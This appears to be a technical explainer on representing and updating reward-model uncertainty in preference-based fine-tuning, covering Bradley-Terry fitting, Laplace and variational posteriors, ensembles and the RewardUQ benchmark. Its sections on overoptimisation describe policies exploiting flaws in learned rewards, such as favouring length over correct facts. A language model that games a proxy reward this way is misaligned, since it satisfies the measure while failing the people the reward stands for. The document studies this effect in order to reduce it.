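# Updating reward-model uncertainty across rounds of preference-based fine-tuning

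## Reward models, posteriors and rounds of fine-tuning

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model according to judgements about which of two responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to give the preferred responses higher scores, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011; the name RLHF came later. They also note that learning the reward separately lets developers evaluate the reward model in isolation.

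A finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions. Most RLHF systems choose one and treat it as correct. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, and update it as comparisons arrive. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) updates the posterior in five steps and argues that the repetition makes the reward better identified, even where accuracy on comparisons is about the same. Whether this is right depends on what "better identified" means and on exactly what the method repeats.

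### From one comparison to a new policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) works through an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. If the annotator picks the second answer, the record of the comparison is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one.

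To learn from the triple, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce labels. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model:

$$
P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.
$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change any of the probabilities.

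With $n$ comparisons, the fitted reward $\hat r$ is the function that makes the observed labels most probable:

$$
\hat r = \arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).
$$

The South African comparison contributes one term to this sum. If the reward model starts with equal scores for the two answers, training raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers the other. The gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma$ of the current difference, which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when the difference reaches three points. In practice, developers build the reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. If they train only that layer, the fit reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

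The next step is to improve the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Maximising $\hat r$ alone would let the policy drift into responses that the comparisons never covered. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

$$
\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].
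$$

In this expression $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy (usually the model before reinforcement learning), and $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rarely gives. Like many other papers, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies the penalty response by response, subtracting the weighted log ratio from each reward before proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates the policy.

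The objective has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to work out how much reward a given divergence can buy:

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},
$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent explains why errors in the reward matter so much more after optimisation than before it. Take two responses that are equally likely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, one of which scores a point higher. With $\tau=1$ the optimal policy gives it 2.7 times the probability of the other, and with $\tau=0.1$ about 22,000 times. If the extra point was a mistake, the policy reproduces the mistake at the same magnification.

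### A posterior over one parameter

A reward with a single parameter is enough to show what a posterior is. Let $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\,\phi(x,y)$, where the feature $\phi$ is 1 if the response cites a source and 0 if it does not. The number $\theta$ is then the value of a citation. Before any data, suppose $\theta$ follows a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which leaves open whether annotators like citations or dislike them. Each comparison sets a response with a citation against one without. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the Bradley-Terry probability of every label:

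$$
p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(\theta\,\Delta\phi_i),
$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\Delta\phi_i$ is the feature of the preferred response minus the feature of the other, so $+1$ if the citing response won and $-1$ if it lost. Bou and colleagues use the same construction with a long vector of weights in place of $\theta$ and features taken from a frozen language model.

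A Gaussian prior times logistic terms has no tidy closed form, so one approximates. The simplest approximation, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives in its general form, is a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak with a width read off the curvature there. In the one-parameter case,

$$
\frac{1}{\text{posterior variance}} = \frac{1}{\text{prior variance}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i),
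$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the $i$-th label at the peak. Suppose the citing response wins three of the first four comparisons, and twelve of sixteen once more labels have come in.

| Comparisons so far | Peak of $\theta$ | Standard deviation | 95% range of $\theta$ | Probability at the peak that the citing response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.00 | −3.9 to 3.9 | 0.50 |
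| 4 (3 won, 1 lost) | 0.84 | 0.96 | −1.0 to 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 16 (12 won, 4 lost) | 1.02 | 0.54 | −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.73 |

This narrowing is called posterior contraction. With many parameters, researchers often measure it by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. With one parameter, the log-determinant is the logarithm of the variance, and here it falls from 1.39 to −0.09 and then to −1.22. Between four comparisons and sixteen, the standard deviation nearly halves, but the ranking of every pair stays the same because the posterior peaks at a positive value of $\theta$ in both cases. The posterior can therefore contract without any change in accuracy, and here the contraction is a real gain in knowledge about $\theta$.

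The labels enter the curvature formula only through the position of the peak, so inconsistent labels do not necessarily widen the posterior. If the first four comparisons had split two against two, the standard deviation would have been 0.89, slightly smaller than with a three-to-one majority. A narrow posterior indicates that plenty of data bore on a parameter, but it does not guarantee that the labels were consistent or the model correct.

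Uncertainty about $\theta$ is epistemic, meaning that it concerns the reward function itself and suitable further data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in labels that would remain even if the reward function were known. Both kinds can lead to the same prediction. If two responses are known to have equal rewards, the next label is equally likely to favour either one, and a thousand more labels would not change that, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the first response is instead either three points better or three points worse, with even odds, the prediction is again 50%, but most of the uncertainty is epistemic, because a single label in favour of the first response raises the probability that it is the better one to 95%.

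Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, makes the split exact. Writing $z$ for the label,

$$
H(z\mid\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(z\mid\theta)\big] + I(z;\theta\mid\mathcal{D}).
$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the label once $\theta$ is fixed, is the aleatoric part. The second term, the mutual information between label and parameter, is the epistemic part. Both pairs above have a total uncertainty of one bit. For the equal pair it is all aleatoric, while for the other pair 0.28 bits are aleatoric and 0.72 epistemic. The split depends on the model of the labels. *RewardUQ* points out that the usual Bradley-Terry set-up treats the reward as a fixed function and puts all the randomness in the label, whereas some other reward models also allow random noise in the reward.

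### Accuracy and identifiability

Predictive accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model ranks the preferred response higher. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function, or one class of equivalent functions. The definition allows for equivalent functions because some ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the constant cancels through $Z(x)$, so reward functions that differ only by such a constant count as equivalent.

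Other ambiguity does harm, because rewards that agree on all the comparison data can disagree on new responses. Let reward A be the number of correct facts in a response and reward B its length in hundreds of words, and suppose every response in the comparison data contains one correct fact per hundred words. For a 300-word response against a 100-word one, A and B both give scores of 3 and 1, and both predict that the longer response wins with probability 0.88. They agree on every pair in the training and test sets, so they have the same accuracy and likelihood however many such pairs one collects. But for a 600-word response with only one correct fact, A gives a score of 1 and B gives a score of 6, so A ranks it well below the 300-word response and B ranks it well above.

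A posterior over two weights, one for facts and one for length, would show the problem in the uncertainty about their difference. The comparisons steadily reduce uncertainty about the sum of the weights. If the priors are independent and equally wide, the difference stays exactly as uncertain as it was at the start, even though the log-determinant of the posterior covariance keeps falling.

Real reward models can also have similar accuracy but rank responses differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. That gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4% (standard deviation 0.8 points) on summarising Reddit posts and 69.2% (0.6 points) on a dialogue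 task, so accuracy, the usual test, barely distinguished them. But the top-scoring response out of 16 candidates differed more than half the time between two models from different pretraining seeds, on both tasks and at every size.

Some of that disagreement may be trivial, since the top few of 16 candidates can be nearly equal in quality. Eisenstein and colleagues found stronger evidence of disagreement when they took the responses that one reward model ranked first and had other reward models score them. The other models gave lower scores, especially if they came from a different pretraining seed, and the gap did not disappear in larger models. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, particularly under a weak KL penalty.

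### Overoptimisation and the gold reward

If a policy trains on reward B, its responses get longer and B keeps rising, while the number of correct facts may stall or drop. This is called overoptimisation, which means policy training that raises the learned reward while the true reward it stands for stalls or falls. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the word more narrowly, for the regime in which a higher learned reward strictly lowers the true one.

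Measuring the effect with people is expensive, because they have to judge the policy's responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised policies against them. The gold reward first rose and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the learned one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that this size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

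How far a policy can safely be optimised depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. They derive this law for an idealised model with Gaussian rewards, and it closely fits their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

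A gold reward is still a network, and an experiment that relies on one may leave out things that matter for uncertainty. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels had none of the considerable aleatoric uncertainty found in human labels.

### Two meanings of "round"

In *The Alignment Auditor*, a round is one part of a fixed dataset. Bou and colleagues generate pairs of responses from two policies, a baseline and an "expert" that they trained to be less toxic, and treat the expert's response as preferred. They divide the pairs into five equal parts and use the posterior from each part as the prior for the next. This is sequential updating, and the natural comparison is single-round fitting, which fits the reward model only once. Bou and colleagues also train policies on the resulting rewards, but they don't add those policies' outputs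 to the dataset as new comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues study iterated fine-tuning. In each of their four rounds, the current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labels the pairs. A much smaller reward model trains on the labels, and the policy trains on that reward model. The next round starts with responses from the new policy. Depending on the variant, data, reward models or policy weights carry over between rounds, but no variant uses a reward posterior.

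In the facts-and-length example, all five parts of the data come from the same source under sequential updating. If facts and length are correlated in the first part, they are also correlated in the fifth, and the posterior can narrow at every step without separating A from B. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to four comparisons and then to twelve more gives the same posterior as applying it once to all sixteen, so dividing the data adds no information. Under iterated fine-tuning, by contrast, a policy that trains on B soon produces long responses with few facts, and these go to the labeller. Suppose the labeller prefers the ordinary 300-word response to the 600-word one with a single fact. That outcome had a probability of 0.88 under reward A and 0.05 under reward B, so this one label favours A by nearly 19 to 1.

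Results about one kind of round do not necessarily hold for the other. A posterior that shrinks over five parts of a fixed dataset gives no evidence about responses that only a later policy would write. When a reward model improves over four cycles of fresh labels, the cause may be that later models have seen different responses and, in some variants, more of them, so the improvement does not show that updating in steps is better than fitting once.

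## How reward models represent uncertainty

The citation example had one parameter, so its posterior was a curve one could draw. A reward model built on a language model has hundreds of millions to tens of billions of parameters, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over them. Each practical method therefore treats some part of the model as uncertain, approximates the posterior over that part, and reduces the result to one number per response or per pair. Most of these numbers are standard deviations in units of reward, but they do not all measure the same thing.

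### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is the many-parameter version of the curvature formula from the citation example. Let the reward be linear, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ is usually the last hidden layer of a frozen language model. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, with covariance

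$$
\Sigma = H^{-1}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top .
$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at its minimum. Each comparison adds curvature only along $\Delta\phi_i$, the direction in which the features of its two responses differ.

Preferences depend on differences in reward, so the useful quantity is the variance of a difference. For responses $y$ and $y'$ with feature difference $\Delta\phi$, the reward difference is $\Delta r=\theta^\top\Delta\phi$. It departs from its fitted value by $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Delta\phi$, and averaging the square of this over the posterior gives

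$$
\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r) = \Delta\phi^\top \Sigma\, \Delta\phi = \Delta\phi_1^2\,\Sigma_{11} + 2\,\Delta\phi_1\Delta\phi_2\,\Sigma_{12} + \Delta\phi_2^2\,\Sigma_{22},
$$

where the last expression is for two features.

Take the facts-and-length example again, with the number of correct facts as the first feature and length in hundreds of words as the second. Suppose there are 40 comparisons. In each, one response has one more fact and 100 more words than its rival, and this fuller response wins 29 times. Each weight has a prior standard deviation of 2, so $\lambda=0.25$. These data bear only on the sum of the weights, which comes out at 0.95. The prior splits the sum evenly, giving 0.48 for each weight. Every $p_i$ is 0.72, and the matrices are

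$$
H = \begin{pmatrix} 8.28 & 8.03\\ 8.03 & 8.28\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.03 & -1.97\\ -1.97 & 2.03\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The large negative covariance means that if facts are worth more than the fit suggests, length is worth less by nearly the same amount.

| First response against second | $\Delta\phi$ | Fitted difference | SD before the data | SD after the data | Probability at the peak that the first wins |
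|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 facts in 200 words, 1 fact in 100 words | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 5 facts in 100 words, 1 fact in 300 words | (4, −2) | 0.95 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 0.72 |
| 3 facts in 300 words, 1 fact in 600 words | (2, −3) | −0.48 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.38 |

The first two rows have the same fitted difference, or reward margin. Some methods, which *RewardUQ* lists separately, use this margin as their measure of uncertainty and treat a preference as uncertain when the margin is small. But the margin comes from a single set of weights, so it does not show how much the difference would change under other plausible weights. Here it assigns the same certainty to a pair whose reward difference the data nearly determine and a pair whose difference they barely constrain. Averaging the prediction over the posterior leaves the first pair at 0.72 but lowers the second to about 0.54.

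Many systems report a separate uncertainty for each response, $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$, which leaves out the correlation between the two rewards in a pair. Suppose the reward for a response with three facts in 300 words has a standard deviation of 1.05, and the reward for one with one fact in 100 words has a standard deviation of 0.35. *RewardUQ* bounds a preference by comparing the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's, which amounts to adding the two standard deviations and gives 1.40. The standard deviation of the difference is only 0.70, because the same error in the weights moves both rewards in the same direction.

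*RewardUQ* also leaves the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ out of $H$, following earlier work on choosing comparisons. The factors change whenever the weights change, and recomputing the sum takes a lot of compute. Since the factors never exceed 0.25, leaving them out at least halves the standard deviation in any direction that the data dominate. In the first row of the table, the standard deviation would fall from 0.35 to 0.16. Leaving out the factors also removes the labels' small influence on the covariance.

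Some Bayesian reward models apply the approximation to low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added to the layers of a frozen network. The reward is not linear in these weights, so a difference in gradients takes the place of the difference in features:

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r)\approx g^\top\Sigma\, g, \qquad g=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y') \ \text{ at } \theta=\hat\theta .
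$$

The full covariance matrix for an adapter with a million weights would have a trillion entries. Developers therefore keep only the diagonal or some blocks of it, which discards some correlations between weights.

### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. If the family is Gaussian, $q(\theta)=\mathcal N(m,S)$, training adjusts the mean $m$ and the covariance $S$ together to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

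$$
\mathrm{ELBO}(m,S)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).
$$

The first term favours weights that make the labels probable, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior. Maximising their sum works because of an identity:

$$
\log p(\mathcal D)=\mathrm{ELBO}(m,S)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\big).
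$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence between $q$ and the posterior by the same amount. The variance of a reward difference is then $\Delta\phi^\top S\,\Delta\phi$.

Reward models with many weights often use a diagonal $S$, which treats the weights as independent. In the facts-and-length example, this distorts the uncertainty badly. The diagonal Gaussian closest to the posterior above gives each weight a variance of $1/8.28=0.12$. The standard deviation in the second row of the table falls from 8.5 to 1.6, although no comparison has separated facts from length. In the first row, where the data are informative, it rises from 0.35 to 0.49. The log-determinant of the covariance is −4.2 instead of −1.4, so by the usual measure of contraction, the diagonal approximation appears to reflect much more information.

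Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, apply variational inference to a different quantity, the probability $z$ that one response beats another. Their reward model reads $N$ example comparisons in its prompt and then scores a new pair. For each response it outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence score. The two utilities set the mean of a Beta distribution over $z$, and the two confidence scores set its concentration $\tau$:

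$$
q(z)=\mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau\big), \qquad \mu=\sigma(u_w-u_l).
$$

The training loss is again a negative ELBO, with an adjustable weight on the divergence from a uniform prior:

$$
-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log z]+\frac{\lambda}{N}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big).
$$

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a single pair is lowest at $\tau=2+N/\lambda$ and $\mu=(1+N/\lambda)/(2+N/\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, one example gives a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, and sixteen examples give 0.94 and 0.05. The optimal confidence therefore depends on the number of examples and the chosen penalty, not on how unfamiliar the new pair is. A trained network may not reach this optimum because it has to fit many pairs with the same weights. The method yields a separate distribution for each pair, so it leaves no posterior over the reward's weights to carry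 into the next round.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models that differ in their random seeds and sometimes also in the sample of comparisons they train on. With $K$ members, the reward is the mean score and the uncertainty is the standard deviation across members:

$$
\bar r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.
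$$

When $K$ is small, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. If the scores are approximately Gaussian, its relative error is about 35% with five members and 16% with twenty.

The members of an ensemble can be whole reward models, adapters on a common network, or small heads on its last layer. Using whole models multiplies training compute and memory by $K$, which is the main reason for using the other two. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one network with 1.3 billion parameters and trained the network along with them. They compared this with three separate reward models. In both cases, they optimised a policy against the lowest of the three scores. The gold reward, averaged over three seeds, was about the same.

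Monte Carlo dropout gets an ensemble from a single network by switching off a random set of units each time the network scores a response. *RewardUQ* applies it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the implied reward of a response is a multiple of the log ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference policies, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Twenty dropout masks give twenty rewards. As above, their mean is the reward estimate and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

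Some of the spread in an ensemble is meaningless because comparisons don't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, and members may learn different values for it. If one member scores two responses at 5 and 3 and another scores them at 1 and −1, the difference is 2 in both cases, yet $u$ is 2.8 for each response. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the training loss, which centres every member's rewards near zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook it.

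The remaining spread measures how much the training outcome depends on whatever differed between runs. Whether it resembles a posterior depends on the starting points. On the facts-and-length data, every gradient step changes the weights for facts and length by the same amount, so a linear head keeps its initial difference between the two. Heads that start from independent draws with a standard deviation of 2 correctly preserve the prior uncertainty about that difference. Heads that all start at zero finish with identical weights, so their spread is zero on every pair, even those unlike anything in the data. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting point.

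### Heads that output a mean and a variance

A mean-variance head outputs two numbers for each response, $\mu$ and $s$, and treats the reward as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train such a head on ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over both draws:

$$
P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\int\sigma(z)\,\mathcal N\big(z;\,\mu_w-\mu_l,\;s_w^2+s_l^2\big)\,dz\;\approx\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{1+\pi(s_w^2+s_l^2)/8}}\right).
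$$

They estimate the integral by sampling. The standard approximation on the right shows that the variance pulls the prediction towards 50%. When the means rank a pair correctly, this pull lowers the probability of the observed label, so training reduces the variance; it increases the variance when they rank the pair wrongly. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, some labels always contradict the means, so the variance stays high.

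This kind of fit depends on the proportions of the labels, not their number. Suppose annotators pick the first response in 7 of 10 comparisons, or in 7,000 of 10,000. The best-fitting mean and variance are the same in both cases, but a reward posterior would be about 30 times narrower in the second. A pair with a single label contains no disagreement, so the fit pushes its variance towards zero even though such pairs have the least data. The variance of one pair also can't be identified from its own labels. A mean difference of 0.85 with no variance predicts a 70% preference, and so does a difference of 1.4 with a combined standard deviation of 2. The variance is constrained only because the same network has to fit many pairs at once.

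Sun and colleagues tested their model by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Its uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels increasingly agreed on the reversed preference, as aleatoric uncertainty should. The spread across an ensemble's members did not follow this pattern, which they count against ensembles. But that spread is not meant to measure label noise, so the result mostly confirms that the two methods measure different things.

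In that test the uncertainty was not $s$ itself. Sun and colleagues argue that a response with a large $s$ can still be clearly better or worse than the others, and they use the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses:

$$
\mathrm{BC}=\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).
$$

The overlap was higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat, and they take this as evidence that it detects epistemic uncertainty. But two responses with the same mean and standard deviation overlap completely, whether the standard deviation is 3 or 0.01, so the overlap, like the reward margin, cannot distinguish uncertain rewards from rewards that are merely close together. It may have been higher on unfamiliar material only because the mean rewards there were closer.

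*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the Gaussian with probabilities over a fixed scale of ratings:

$$
P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sum_{a}p(a\mid x,y_w)\sum_{b<a}p(b\mid x,y_l),
$$

where $a$ and $b$ run over the ratings. Such a distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp of annotators, which a single Gaussian cannot. The paper treats the variance of the ratings as a measure of the model's confidence, but the objection about numbers of labels applies here too. Training moves a preferred response's probability towards the top rating and a rejected one's towards the bottom, so even a few consistent labels produce a sharp distribution.

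### The RewardUQ comparison

Most studies that use reward uncertainty pick one method and report only how well the final policy performs. *RewardUQ* instead uses one procedure to evaluate the uncertainty estimates from four methods.

| Method | What training adjusts | Uncertainty of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 two-layer heads with 128 units per layer, on a frozen network | Standard deviation across heads |
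| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head | Standard deviation across adapters |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A whole language model, through DPO | Standard deviation across 20 dropout masks |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on a frozen network | Laplace standard deviation |

The researchers used base models from two families. Qwen 3 is a series of general-purpose language models, which they used in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout methods take a lot of compute, so the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They tuned settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons, and also trained on preference data from Skywork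 (77,000 comparisons) and Tulu 3 (273,000), for one pass each. They tested the models on RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

Every method gives an interval $r\pm\beta u$ for each response. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With $A$ for accuracy, CT for the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and CF for the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

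$$
\mathrm{RS}_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{CT}}{A+\alpha(1-A)}-\frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-A)+\alpha A}, \qquad \alpha=0.2.
$$

At $\alpha=0$ the score depends only on how confidence is distributed among right and wrong predictions, and at $\alpha=1$ it reduces to $\mathrm{CT}-\mathrm{CF}$.

Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate and confident about three quarters of its correct predictions and one quarter of its wrong ones. Then CT is 0.60, CF is 0.05 and the score is 0.58. With intervals of zero width, the same model is confident about everything and scores 0.40. With intervals so wide that it is confident about only a fifth of its correct predictions and none of its wrong ones, it scores 0.19. A model that expresses no uncertainty can therefore score higher than a very cautious one that makes no confident mistakes.

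Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, one sorts the predictions into bins. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, with average predicted probability $\bar p_m$ and observed frequency $f_m$, the expected calibration error is

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m-\bar p_m\big|.
$$

A model that predicts 80% where the event happens 70% of the time contributes 0.1, in proportion to the size of the bin. For the intervals, *RewardUQ* adds an expected bound calibration error (EBCE). It bins the upper limits on the preference probability in the same way and counts only cases where the observed frequency exceeds the limit:

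$$
\mathrm{EBCE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(f_m-\bar p^{\,\mathrm{upper}}_m,\,0\big).
$$

Lower limits need no separate measure because swapping the two responses turns a lower limit into an upper one. The researchers considered only settings with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, then chose the ones with the highest ranking score.

No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The size and initialisation of the base model mattered most. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, especially for the two methods that leave the network frozen. From a generic Qwen 3 model, those two did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the network's features to the task. Larger models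 brought diminishing returns because they were more overconfident. Confident correct predictions became more common with size, but confident mistakes did not decline as fast. Calibration differed little, with ECE generally below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, apart from a sharp spike in EBCE for the head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

These calibration figures are weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty. ECE tests the predicted probability, so a single reward model with no posterior can score well on it. EBCE penalises only limits that are too tight, so very wide intervals would score perfectly. The width also depends on $\beta$, which was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so the intervals do not all represent the same probability level.

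The effect of initialisation also shows that a posterior over the last layer omits uncertainty about the features below it. A Bayesian head on a Skywork network bases its posterior on its own 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and treats the network's features, which depend on 26 million more, as certain. *RewardUQ* deliberately did not train policies against its reward models, to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore do not establish whether the intervals widen on responses that an optimised policy would write.

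### Errors that ensemble members share

Members of an ensemble can agree because the data determine the answer, or because they share a bias that the data don't rule out. A shared pretrained network can cause such a bias. Suppose its features represent length three times as strongly as the number of correct facts. Linear heads that start near zero then learn a weight on length three times as large, and because the length feature is also three times as large, length accounts for nine tenths of the combined effect. If one fact and 100 words together add about one point, every head scores a 600-word response with one fact about 2.5 points higher than a 300-word response with three. All the members predict that the longer response wins with a probability of 0.92. If people care only about facts, every member is wrong, even though the spread of their predictions is close to zero.

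A Laplace posterior on the same features does better. It would give the same 2.5 points a standard deviation of about 9.5, because the training data never covered responses that differ in this way on the two features. But if the network does not register correct facts, length is the only feature left, and the Laplace posterior puts the long response about three points ahead with a standard deviation of only one. The standard deviation is this small because a posterior over the last layer cannot account for a distinction that the earlier layers have lost.

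Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much shared pretraining matters by building two kinds of five-member ensemble from their T5 reward models. One kind combined models from different pretraining runs, and the other combined models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. On the summarisation task, when a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked from 64 candidates, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining run gave the same picks 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning therefore misses more than half of the disagreement that different pretraining would reveal.

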